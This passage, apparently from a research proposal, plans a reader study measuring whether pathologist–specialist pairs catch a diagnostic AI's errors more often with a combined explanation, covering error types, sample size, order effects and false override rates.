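- **Data errors**, in which the sequencing report belongs to another patient. The pathologist might find these by comparing the report with the original laboratory data.
- **Weighting errors**, in which the model reads everything correctly but gives a combination of findings too much weight. These would probably require both specialists.

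The researchers could create weighting errors by altering the fusion step in a copy of the model, and should then calculate the explanation from that copy. If they wrote the explanation by hand, a pair might catch the error only because the explanation didn't fit the prediction, and we would learn little about explanations of a model's own mistakes.

The main outcome would be the catch rate with the combined explanation compared with separate explanations. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 30% to 45%. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of wrong outputs that pairs must review with each display is

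n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.45. This gives about 160. Thirty pairs would review 270 wrong outputs with each display, which leaves a margin because results from the same pair or the same case tend to be alike. The trial would therefore need about 60 specialists. It would have only 90 reviews of each kind of error per display, so it could reliably detect only a large improvement for a single kind, such as a rise from 30% to 50%.

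The order of the displays could affect the results. A pair that had seen interactions in one session might look for them in the next, even if that session showed separate explanations. The researchers could check for this by comparing the first sessions alone, although that would use only a third of the data.

The trial would also have to report the false override rate. With 450 correct outputs per display and a false override rate of about 10%, it could measure a change in that rate to within about 4 percentage points at best. That is too imprecise to show whether the explanation would improve diagnoses in a hospital whose software is wrong in 5% of cases, because a 0.8-point increase in the false override rate there would cancel a 15-point rise in the catch rate. Measuring a change that small would take about 11,000 correct outputs per display, so researchers would probably have to collect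 them in routine care, after a reader study had shown that the explanation helped clinicians catch errors.
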